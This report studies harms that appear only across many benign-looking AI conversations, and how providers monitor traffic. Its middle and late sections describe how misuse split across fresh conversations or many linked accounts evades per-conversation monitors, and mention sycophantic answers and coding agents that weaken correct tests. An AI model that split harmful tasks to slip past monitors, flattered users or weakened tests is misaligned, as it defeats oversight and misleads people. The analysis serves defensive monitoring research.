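# Harms visible only in aggregate across many individually benign AI interactions

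## What aggregate harm is and how AI traffic is checked today

Aggregate harm is harm that appears only across many interactions with an AI system, each of which a careful reviewer would allow on its own. The interactions may come from one person who gathers the parts of a fraud over several weeks, or from millions of strangers who ask ordinary questions and receive much the same answer. Companies that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can miss this kind of harm because most of their safety checks judge each conversation (one continuous exchange between a user and an AI system, also called a session) by its own contents.

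The problem came up in practice in October 2024, when Anthropic released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the page's design or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and the request would look the same either way.

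### The test, and what falls outside it

Harm is aggregate when a set of conversations does damage even though a careful reviewer would allow each one on its own. The reviewer sees only one conversation at a time, without account history or information about other users.

The word "careful" excludes ordinary misses, such as when a weak filter lets through an outright request for malware that a better filter would have caught from the same text. The condition about damage excludes heavy use alone. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that a focus on catastrophes leads people to overlook harms that build up through everyday use. They use the history of social media to identify mechanisms to investigate, without assuming that repeated AI use is harmful.

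Aggregate harm can be defined more exactly when the misuse is deliberate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) consider a user with a harmful aim h who sends a series of requests q₁ to qₖ. The requests together accomplish h, but no single request does. In symbols, ⋃qᵢ ⊨ h but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i, where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". If each qᵢ is a conversation instead of a request, the definition describes split misuse, in which a user divides a harmful task into harmless-looking requests across conversations or accounts. The definition does not cover the millions of strangers who receive the same answer, because none of them has a harmful aim.

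The benchmark that Pramod and his co-authors built keeps all the requests in one transcript. Its harmful tasks run to between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a monitor that reads the whole transcript has all the evidence in front of it. It may still judge badly, but nothing is missing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests for something similar in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the wider conversation can. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, a study of misuse spread over time, draw the line clearly. A user can put every piece of a task into one prompt, spread the pieces over successive turns of one conversation, or start a fresh conversation for each. Only the fresh conversations can produce aggregate harm, because the model begins each one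 with no record of the others while the user keeps everything. (Assistants with a memory that carries over between conversations blur this line, and Isak and Dressman set them aside.)

Rare outputs that are harmful in themselves also fail the test. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million answers, heavy traffic makes it nearly certain that somebody will receive them, but a reviewer who read that conversation would see the harm at once. Some published examples of cumulative harm seem to belong in this category. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the non-consensual deepfake images that the chatbot Grok generated, about 6,700 an hour at the peak. It rates a single image at severity 2 or 3 but the millions together at 4 or 5. The scale made the harm worse, but a careful reviewer would have stopped the first image.

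### Four ways harm adds up

Some harm comes from combining complementary pieces of benign help. For example, a user could get an invoice template from one conversation, a polite payment reminder from another and a list of a company's suppliers from a third, then use them in a false-billing scheme. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a hypothetical hacking group that can break into familiar systems but faces a target built on unfamiliar software. An assistant that explains the architecture, interprets logs and adapts existing code gives only permissible help, yet that help may remove the one obstacle that would have made the group give up. The example is not empirical evidence, but it suggests that the provider's records may show only part of the crime, because the group supplies the rest itself.

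Repeated requests can cause harm even if nobody combines the outputs. One letter objecting to a housing plan is ordinary, but if a single campaigner asks an AI for 40,000, each in a different voice, planning officers can no longer tell what residents think. The same paper explains that many institutions rely on large-scale action normally requiring time, money or labour, and that AI can reduce those requirements enough for such action to overwhelm a system built for human-scale input.

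Convergence can cause harm even when every answer is good. If ten thousand people ask an assistant where to put their retirement savings and each receives the same sensible suggestion, a fall in one fund hits all of them on the same day. A reviewer might well praise each answer, but together the answers remove the variety that used to spread mistakes and bad luck over different people at different times.

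An assistant can also nudge each person slightly in the same direction. For example, it might describe one of two equally good heat pumps slightly more favorably than the other. No reader could point to a false sentence, but the second manufacturer could lose a tenth of its sales within a year. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that small pushes away from accuracy, honesty or competence compound across a population when people use AI billions of times a day. That depends on the pushes pointing the same way, since random errors of the same size would largely cancel out. The paper relies on research linking social media to shifts in adolescent mental health. Li and his co-authors treat this kind of comparison as a reason for study, not as a finding.

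A campaign is a set of interactions, often from several accounts, that serves one actor's purpose. Assembly and repetition are usually part of a campaign, while convergence and nudging can cause harm without any bad actor. A provider can end a campaign by banning the accounts, but bans don't prevent harm that arises when a million users each ask a legitimate question.

People disagree about how much of this a provider should have to catch. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* contrasts its own position with that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects still pass through people and institutions. On their view, the planning office can ask for proof of address and the bank can stop the false invoice. That is partly fair, but it assumes both institutions can keep up, and they may have designed their defences when it took forty thousand people to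 send forty thousand letters.

### A precedent from financial regulation

Financial regulators have faced a version of this problem with computer failures. A regulation made under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers how financial firms handle such failures, requires firms to add together related incidents that share a root cause. If one faulty update stalls a bank's payment system for a few minutes on six occasions, the bank has to consider the six stalls together, even though each is minor on its own.

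*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* compares AI rules with DORA and finds that they have nothing comparable. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. The EU's AI Act refers to risks that can spread at scale but provides no way of detecting patterns.

DORA shows that a regulator can judge small events as a group without treating any one of them as serious. The rule also depends on two things that AI providers often lack. The bank has records of all six stalls, and the faulty update links them. An AI provider sees only its own traffic, and two conversations from the same scheme may contain no text that connects them.

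### How providers check traffic now

As a first layer of protection, providers train their models to refuse certain requests. They measure how often the model replies safely and how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's replies to severe biology requests as safe 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for its predecessor. The share of benign biology requests handled without a needless refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

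AI companies also run classifiers alongside the model. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as requests for malware, and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic makes its classifiers by prompting or specially training Claude models, and runs several at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). They check what users type, as well as Claude's responses before or after they are delivered (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) runs classifiers on images and audio as well as text.

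Thoroughly checking every exchange would take too much computing power because the volume is so large, trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in Anthropic's case. Anthropic therefore uses a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only those it flags to a slower, more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. The first classifier flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University. It needs little computing power partly because it uses signals inside the model as the model writes, without reading the text separately.

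OpenAI's system is similar. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a specially trained reasoning model matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abuse detection on online platforms, describes much the same division of labour, with small, fast models handling most content and large ones handling ambiguous cases.

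When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's response or hand the request to a less capable model, instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it handed flagged requests to a less capable model. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them so cautiously that they caught some harmless requests.

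Human review comes last and covers very little of the traffic. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI escalates it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, manual review, after which it may restrict or ban the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But Sumers and colleagues point out that having people read conversations that no classifier has flagged is impractical at this scale and raises privacy concerns, so people normally never see a conversation that automated checks don't flag.

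Neither company regards these checks as sufficient. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. Anthropic says in its September 2026 announcement for business customers that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse. Both companies have begun to add systems that compare conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions better handling of context across conversations and, for high-risk users, monitors that use more of that context.

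### How to measure a monitor

Four quantities describe how well any of these monitors works. The counts below are invented and assume a million conversations, of which 100 are actually harmful.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| Total | 590 | 999,410 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 500 out of 999,900, or 0.05%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 90 out of 590, or about 15%. The base rate is how common real cases are in the traffic, here one in 10,000.

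A monitor with 90% recall and a tiny false-positive rate is therefore wrong in more than five of every six flags. Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate of harmful conversations. When b is very small, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by so much that even a small f produces far more false flags than correct ones. If ten times as many conversations were harmful, the same monitor's precision would rise to about 64%, and on a test set that is half harmful it would exceed 99.9%.

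That last figure is why benchmark scores can mislead. Misuse is rare in real traffic but common in benchmarks, so Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate of under 10% instead of the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall that shifts with the share of harmful cases. This makes monitors comparable, but 10% is a high limit. In the table's million conversations, it would allow almost 100,000 false flags for 90 real ones. That might be acceptable for a first-stage screen, but not for a system that refuses users or sends every flag to a person.

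Production systems that refuse users aim for a far lower false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that its system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. United Nations University gives the same number as a false-positive rate, down from 0.38% for the earlier version. A refusal rate also counts justified refusals, but the two rates are nearly equal when almost all traffic is harmless.

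None of these rates measures aggregate harm when the unit counted is a conversation. All 40,000 of the campaigner's letters would appear in the table among the 999,400 harmless conversations that the monitor correctly passed.

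## Why a check on one conversation misses these harms

Thousands of freelancers ask an assistant for a polite reminder about an invoice that is two weeks overdue. A fraudster with a false invoice wants the same reminder and has no reason to word the request differently. A single-conversation check, meaning any classifier, model or person that judges a conversation only by its own contents, has to treat the fraudster and the freelancer alike because their requests contain the same words.

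Stricter blocking affects both the fraudster and the freelancers. A check that refuses every such reminder stops all of them, and one that refuses a random 30% stops 30% of each group. Whatever the rule, its recall on this text equals its false-positive rate, and because freelancers vastly outnumber fraudsters, they receive nearly all the refusals.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves a general limit on monitors of this kind. A monitor in effect picks a set of texts to block, and that choice fixes both its recall and its false-positive rate. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between those two rates that any set of texts can produce. So for every monitor, however capable,

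recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

TV is 0 when harmful and harmless users send identical texts and 1 when their texts never overlap. At a TV of 0.1, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests can catch at most about 10% of harmful ones. Xu studied leaks of one customer's data to another, but the inequality holds for any two sources of text.

Overlap is common because what makes a request harmful often lies outside its text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, such as whether a company has authorised a security test. The check has only T, plus whatever the user reveals about I and C. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of test prompts, isolates intent by including benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each task that differ only in how they frame the purpose.

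Schwarz also measured how often strict blocking stops legitimate requests that share a topic with harmful ones. He took simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, set each to catch about 95% of harmful requests in general test data, and applied them to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. Across five models, the classifiers caught between 94% and 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. The wording within each pair did differ, which a better classifier could use to tell the requests apart, but there would be no such difference with the invoice reminder.

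### Convergence is a different problem

A check on one conversation can miss the fraudster because the user's intent is hidden. An investigator who knew that intent could rightly refuse the request. But when ten thousand savers receive the same sensible suggestion about their retirement money, even someone who knew everything about one saver and one conversation would have no reason to refuse, because the saver asked an honest question and got a good answer.

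The harm comes from how the answers are distributed across people. One assistant might recommend the same fund to everybody, while another divides its recommendations evenly among that fund and nine equally good ones. A reviewer who sees a single recommendation of the shared fund cannot tell which assistant wrote it. Withholding that answer wouldn't help either, since one saver would lose good advice while all the others still held the same fund.

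Detecting a slight slant also takes many answers. Xu shows that testing whether two distributions of answers are identical or differ by at least ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples from each. If an assistant favors one of two equally good heat pumps by ten percentage points, a tester needs roughly a hundred answers to notice. If it favors one by a single point, the tester needs roughly ten thousand.

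One of Xu's experiments concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. When the user is right, an honest assistant and a sycophantic one give the same reply. Monitors that read one such reply averaged 49.6% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed), no better than chance. When Xu also gave them the assistant's reply to the same question with the user's opinion reversed, and a rule for comparing the two, the average rose to 83.9%. Results varied widely, and one model stayed at about 50% even with both replies. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes the same limitation in audits of AI agents, where judges that read one record at a time miss failures visible only across several.

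### Weak traces and how they add up

Fragments of a harmful task rarely match ordinary traffic as exactly as in the invoice example, which assumed that fraudsters and freelancers send identical text. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fragments of dangerous questions that leading models refuse with fragments of hazardous-sounding questions that the same models answer. Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, could still barely tell them apart. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning that it scored the fragment of a refused question higher in 60% of random pairings, against 50% for guessing. After training on examples from the same source, it reached 0.76.

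That signal is too weak to justify refusing anyone, but it isn't zero. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) explains the traces as subtle features that the pieces of a task inherit from their shared objective.

A careful reader can miss such features. Xu once built a test from pairs of personal details, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else, that were supposed to look equally plausible. Two leading language models approved all 40 sets. Yet a simple count revealed a pattern that was not visible in any single pair. The other person's detail was the larger or later value in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked.

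Weak traces become useful when a monitor can combine them. Suppose that each request in a series is 1.3 times as likely to come from a campaign as from an ordinary user. This number is a likelihood ratio, and for independent requests the ratios multiply. Twenty requests give 1.3²⁰, or about 190 to 1, and fifty give 1.3⁵⁰, or about 500,000 to 1. (These odds measure the strength of the evidence and still need weighing against how rare campaigns are.)

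The sequential probability ratio test, a standard procedure, turns this into a decision rule. *DKVE* (2026), a paper on encrypted messaging, describes a monitor that adds up the logarithms of the ratios and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. The upper limit is log((1 − β)/α), where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and β the tolerated rate of misses. If a provider accepts one false alarm per thousand ordinary users and one miss per ten campaigns, the upper limit is log 900, about 6.8. Each request adds log 1.3, about 0.26, so the total crosses the upper limit at the 26th request. *SafeDream* (2026) applies a related method to successive turns of one conversation, subtracting the average score of harmless conversations at each turn so that only a persistent rise accumulates.

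The example understates how many requests are needed, because it assumes that every request is evidence of a campaign. Suppose a particular phrase appears in 13% of campaign requests and 10% of ordinary ones. A request with the phrase still has a ratio of 1.3, but one without it has a ratio of about 0.97, which counts slightly in the user's favour. On average, it would then take more than 1,100 campaign requests to reach odds of 190 to 1.

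The larger problem is that real traces are not independent. A hospital's network administrator might ask fifty questions about passwords and firewalls, each faintly suspicious only because of the administrator's job. Once the job is clear from the first few questions, the rest add almost no evidence. If one innocent fact explains every trace, fifty requests are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds stay at 1.3 to 1.

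Most cases fall between these extremes. If every pair of requests has the same correlation ρ, n requests provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When n is large, even a modest correlation removes most of the evidence that n independent requests would provide.

| Requests | Odds if independent | Odds if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 20 | about 190 to 1 | about 6 to 1 |
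| 50 | about 500,000 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |
| Any number | no upper limit | at most about 14 to 1 |

A monitor that multiplied the administrator's ratios as if they were independent would assign a near-certain probability to a campaign that did not exist. Collecting more requests of the same kind would make the error worse. The monitor needs traces with different causes, or it needs to compare the administrator with other network administrators instead of with users in general. Exact repetition is the easiest kind of dependence to remove, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor discards duplicates before adding up scores.

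Dependence between requests can also strengthen the evidence. An invoice template, a payment reminder and a list of another company's suppliers are each unremarkable, but few ordinary users need all three. Together they can be much stronger evidence of misuse than the product of their separate likelihood ratios, and a monitor that scores each request and then discards its contents will miss this.

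### Longer context, memory and better classifiers

Giving a classifier more context helps it catch only the harms that lie within one conversation. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a small safety classifier, reports that some of the classifier's apparent errors were prompts that nobody could classify without the surrounding turns. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes replacing separate checks on prompts and answers with a classifier that reads each answer together with what led to it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. That is roughly half the rate, though two cases are weak evidence.

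Monitors are good at detecting a divided task when one transcript contains all of it. The best ones that Pramod and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.95, but they were poor at flagging the task at the right time, after the agent's first harmful step and before it finished the task.

A new conversation removes this advantage. Isak and Dressman tested two harmful tasks on nine models in 1,080 runs. The attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time with everything in one prompt, 26% over successive turns, and 37.4% with a fresh conversation for each part. Among the failures, the share due to refusals fell, which suggests that the models' safeguards were detecting the harmful purpose less often. But separate conversations made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

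Memory lets a check use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and the system keeps them for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI designed those tests around difficult cases, so the gains are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. At launch the summaries covered only those two subjects, though they might later be extended to biology and cybersecurity.

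OpenAI also uses an account's recent history in a cruder way. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, a high volume of potentially risky biology or cybersecurity requests can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends for a while, including unrelated requests. No single conversation would reveal that volume, but a busy security professional can trigger the checks too. OpenAI lets such professionals apply for an access programme intended to reduce the friction.

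Both measures track only one account at a time. If the parts of a task arrive from several accounts, each account's history is short and looks harmless. Connecting the parts then requires cross-account analysis, a search for patterns across the conversations of many accounts. Memory helps even less with the retirement savers, because their individual histories contain no sign of harm.

Memory features built for convenience can weaken safety. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that models complied with harmful requests more often when stored memories matched the theme of the request, such as memories of a user's money troubles when that user asked for help with a financial crime. The memories were benign, but they made the request seem justified. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a similar effect in coding agents. Notes from legitimate repairs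 of outdated software tests later led the agents to weaken correct tests.

How much a better classifier could help depends on why the current one fails. Xu divides a monitor's errors into those no monitor could avoid because the texts overlap, those caused by missing background knowledge, and those caused by failing to use a signal the monitor could recognise. The last group can be large. In one experiment, the leaked detail was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy.

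Adding one sentence that told the models to check whether the detail was the right kind of thing raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models that Xu retested. Where the leaked detail was as plausible as the genuine one, the models stayed at chance even with the added sentence, and lengthening the transcript from 2 turns to 64 did not help either. Schwarz's results are consistent with this. He trained classifiers on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, and the classifiers could tell the two apart in all three models he tested. Classifiers can therefore improve a good deal where the wording differs, and perhaps make the weak signals that a cross-account monitor would collect clearer, but they cannot distinguish between two people who send the same words.

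### Information leaking through permitted answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a formal account of how permitted answers can do harm together. They measure what the recipient learns, regardless of whether any one answer breaks a rule. Let q be a dangerous question, a* its correct answer, and h the information that a person has gathered from an assistant's replies. The "impermissible information leakage" is

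IIL = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ].

Here p(a* | q) is the person's confidence in the correct answer beforehand, and p(a* | h, q) is their confidence in it afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the person still has almost no confidence in the correct answer.

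A reviewer can approve every reply and still miss the harm because, under this definition, leakage depends on the whole collection h and on what the person already knew. The same reply may add nothing to what an expert knows but give a novice the last missing piece, and the provider can't observe what either of them knows.

Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a safeguard could guarantee. Suppose it limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε, even in the worst case, but has no record of earlier replies. They prove that the total leakage from k answers in separate conversations is at most kε plus a term for dependence between the answers. If that term is zero, forty answers limited to 0.05 each could leak up to 2.0, as much as the jump from 10% to 90%. Most sets of forty answers would leak far less, but a provider that wants to guarantee a fixed total has to lower the limit on each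 answer as the number of conversations grows.

That guarantee also limits what honest users can learn. One safeguard that satisfies the limit gives the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is the allowance divided by the worst-case leakage. If a single answer could leak 0.5 and the allowance is 0.05, then t is 0.1, and an honest user who asks the same question gets the real answer one time in ten. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that, under any safeguard of this type, how much an honest user can learn depends on how far the knowledge they want differs from what an adversary wants.

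The account depends on a list of dangerous questions and on assumptions about what adversaries already know, and a provider has neither in full. It also covers only harm that comes from learning something forbidden, so it misses cases such as a campaigner generating 40,000 letters about a housing plan or savers all buying the same fund.

### Tests before release have the same limit

Developers usually test a model before release by giving it dangerous prompts and scoring each response. The usual measure is the share of attempts that produce an explicitly forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues criticise this measure because a person can gather harmful information without receiving such an output.

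Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues show that how safe a model appears can depend heavily on whether a hazardous question is asked directly or in parts. They gave models fifty hazardous multiple-choice biology questions, first directly and then as sets of harmless-looking parts. When the questions were divided, the share of correct final answers rose from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5 and from 3% to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini, which refused far fewer of the direct questions, rose only from 77.7% to 81.2%. GPT-5's safety lead over o3-mini was therefore about 76 percentage points on the direct questions and about 31 on the divided ones. The scores include lucky guesses, so they overstate what an attacker would learn, but the difference between the two tests is still large.

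Questions that models willingly answer cannot be used to measure safeguards. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set on hazardous knowledge, so the set could not be used to test whether any safeguard would detect misuse.

Many developers now test whole conversations as well as single prompts. Anthropic reported both kinds of result for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In its tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful prompts somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor over several turns. Tests of several turns can catch a conversation that gradually becomes dangerous, but they cover only that conversation. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that tests of one session therefore give too little weight to harms that develop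 slowly, such as entrenched beliefs and growing reliance on the model.

OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries are an exception, because they score a response in light of earlier conversations. Li and colleagues propose going further, with tests that vary the order in which a user discloses things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. They argue that simulated users can show whether a model keeps up a risky pattern, but only evidence from real people can show that anyone becomes distressed or dependent.

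Even a long simulated history follows only one user. To test for convergence, a developer would have to ask the model the same question many times, worded as different people would word it, and score the answers as a group. The developer could do this before release and without using private conversations, but the test cannot show how many people will follow the advice.

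## Choosing what to group together and linking accounts

A provider that wants to find harm across conversations has to decide which conversations to look at together. Suppose the campaigner who wants 40,000 letters about a housing plan spreads the work over 4,000 accounts. A monitor that reads one account at a time finds ten letters in each, roughly as many as an active residents' group might send. Grouping every letter about the plan would reveal all 40,000, but the letters would not show whether one person ordered them or thousands of residents did.

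### Five possible units

The smallest unit is a single conversation. A monitor needs only its text, but by definition cannot detect any of the four kinds of aggregate harm (assembly, repetition, convergence and nudging) from one conversation alone. It can still score or summarise each conversation and keep the result, which makes larger groups easier to examine.

One account's history can reveal assembly and repetition if the same person does everything under one login. It would show a fraudster who collected an invoice template in March and a supplier list in April, or a campaigner who requested 40,000 letters. The provider has to keep the conversations, or notes on them, for as long as such a scheme might run. The history doesn't reveal convergence, and it usually doesn't reveal nudging either, because someone buying a heat pump asks about it for a week and gets too few answers to show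 a slight slant.

A provider can detect assembly and repetition by an actor who uses several logins if it has evidence linking the accounts. Linking them requires records of who paid, where requests came from, when they arrived and what software sent them, as well as the conversations. The provider has to keep these records for all users, which reduces their privacy somewhat, because it does not know in advance which accounts it will want to compare.

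Providers can also group requests by subject, regardless of who sent them. This requires access to the content of many users' conversations but no evidence about identity. Grouping by subject can reveal repetition, such as the housing letters, and convergence on a particular question, because it puts the answers to all the savers side by side. It is less effective at detecting assembly, because the parts may concern different subjects. A request for an invoice template and a request for a list of another company's suppliers would fall into separate groups, each with thousands of similar but innocent requests.

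The whole user population is the right unit for studying convergence and nudging. A provider could draw 10,000 answers about heat pumps at random, remove the account names and count how often they favor each manufacturer. To find out whether a slant did any damage, it would also need to know which pumps people bought, which it has no record of. Campaigns are hard to see at this level because even 40,000 letters would barely change the totals of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

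A provider therefore needs to group interactions in several ways at once. Grouping by linked accounts is the hardest, because the provider has to infer which accounts belong together.

### Signals that link accounts

Payment details are usually strong evidence that accounts are linked, since strangers rarely share a bank card. But a company may pay for thirty staff accounts with one card, and free accounts may have no card.

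IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, are weaker evidence for linking accounts than they seem. In *One IP address, many users*, a blog post from the internet company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed explain that security systems have long treated each address as a single accountable party. One address in the older IPv4 format may now represent hundreds or thousands of people, partly because internet carriers put many customers behind a shared address.

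According to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025), each carrier-shared IP address produced about 16 times as many requests as an unshared one. The shared addresses were three times as likely to hit traffic limits, although their scores for bot-like behaviour were similar. They make up a higher proportion of countries' addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia than elsewhere, so a provider that links accounts by address would probably make more mistakes about people there.

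Accounts that start, pause and stop together may be connected, especially if they do so at odd hours or in response to the same event. But students may also all start at nine o'clock simply because their class begins then.

Request metadata is the information sent with a request other than its text, such as which program sent it. A rare combination of settings shared by two accounts suggests that the same operator runs both, but sharing a popular app's default settings is very weak evidence of this.

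Repeated prompt structure means that accounts send different questions in the same template, with the same instructions in the same order. This is good evidence that the accounts share software but weaker evidence that they share an owner, because people copy prompts from one another and an app may add the same instructions to every customer's question.

Signals that share a cause add little to one another, as with the network administrator's fifty questions. Thirty people in one office may share an address, a prompt template and similar working hours because they work together.

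### Splitting one actor and merging strangers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains two errors in linking accounts. A monitor can treat one actor as several and miss a harmful task, or it can merge unrelated people whose innocent requests look harmful together, and the provider may then block them.

Both errors can be large. Suppose again that each request is 1.3 times as likely to come from a campaign as from an ordinary user, and that the requests are independent. Fifty requests from one account give odds of about 500,000 to 1. If the fifty requests come from ten accounts that send five each, and the provider cannot link the accounts, the odds for each account are less than 4 to 1, too weak to justify action.

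Merging has the opposite effect. Thirty students on a computer security course might each send one such request from the same school address. A monitor that treated them as one person would calculate odds of about 2,600 to 1, well past the limit of 900 to 1 in the earlier example.

The number of false links also rises quickly as a service grows, because the provider compares pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. A rule that wrongly linked one pair in a million would create about 500,000 false links, while a campaign of 100 accounts contains only 4,950 real links. Links can also form chains. If a shared card connects account A to account B, and a shared address connects B to C, a monitor may put all three in one group. A single false link can therefore merge two large, unrelated groups.

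Resellers and app developers create a similar problem inside a single account. An app built on a provider's model may send questions from 50,000 customers through one account, and the provider may see them as one extremely busy user. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation that does not label its users can temporarily lose access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the organisation gives each user a distinct "safety identifier", OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

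The identifier doesn't have to reveal who a user is. Vercel runs a gateway that businesses use to reach several companies' models. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a business can turn its internal number for a user into a scrambled code of up to 64 characters and attach it to each request. Vercel passes the code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whichever serves the request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such codes but does not require them.

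These codes help with merging but do little about splitting. A person who opens two accounts with the same app will normally get two codes. For visitors who have not signed in, OpenAI suggests a session code, which may change on the next visit. The provider must also trust the business to label its users honestly, and a fraudulent reseller has no reason to do so.

### The distillation campaigns

The clearest public example of large-scale linkage concerns distillation, which means training a less capable model on a stronger one's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to improve rival models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which violated its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from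 China.

In one of the prompts, which Anthropic quotes approximately, the sender tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Anyone with sales figures to analyze might send that, and a careful reviewer would allow it. According to Anthropic, the pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Each answer could then be used as a training example.

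The totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account, but the spread was very uneven. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, while Moonshot had more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. Even with 999 accounts, Moonshot would have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account, about five times the overall mean. The DeepSeek and MiniMax accounts together would then have averaged fewer than 600. A limit on exchanges per account that caught Moonshot's typical account could therefore miss most DeepSeek and MiniMax accounts.

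Anthropic linked the accounts using different evidence in each case. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to see, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

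Some of this evidence, such as a shared payment card, can link fifty accounts without showing who was behind them. That is enough to count their requests as a group, but publicly accusing a company requires stronger evidence, such as metadata that leads to particular employees.

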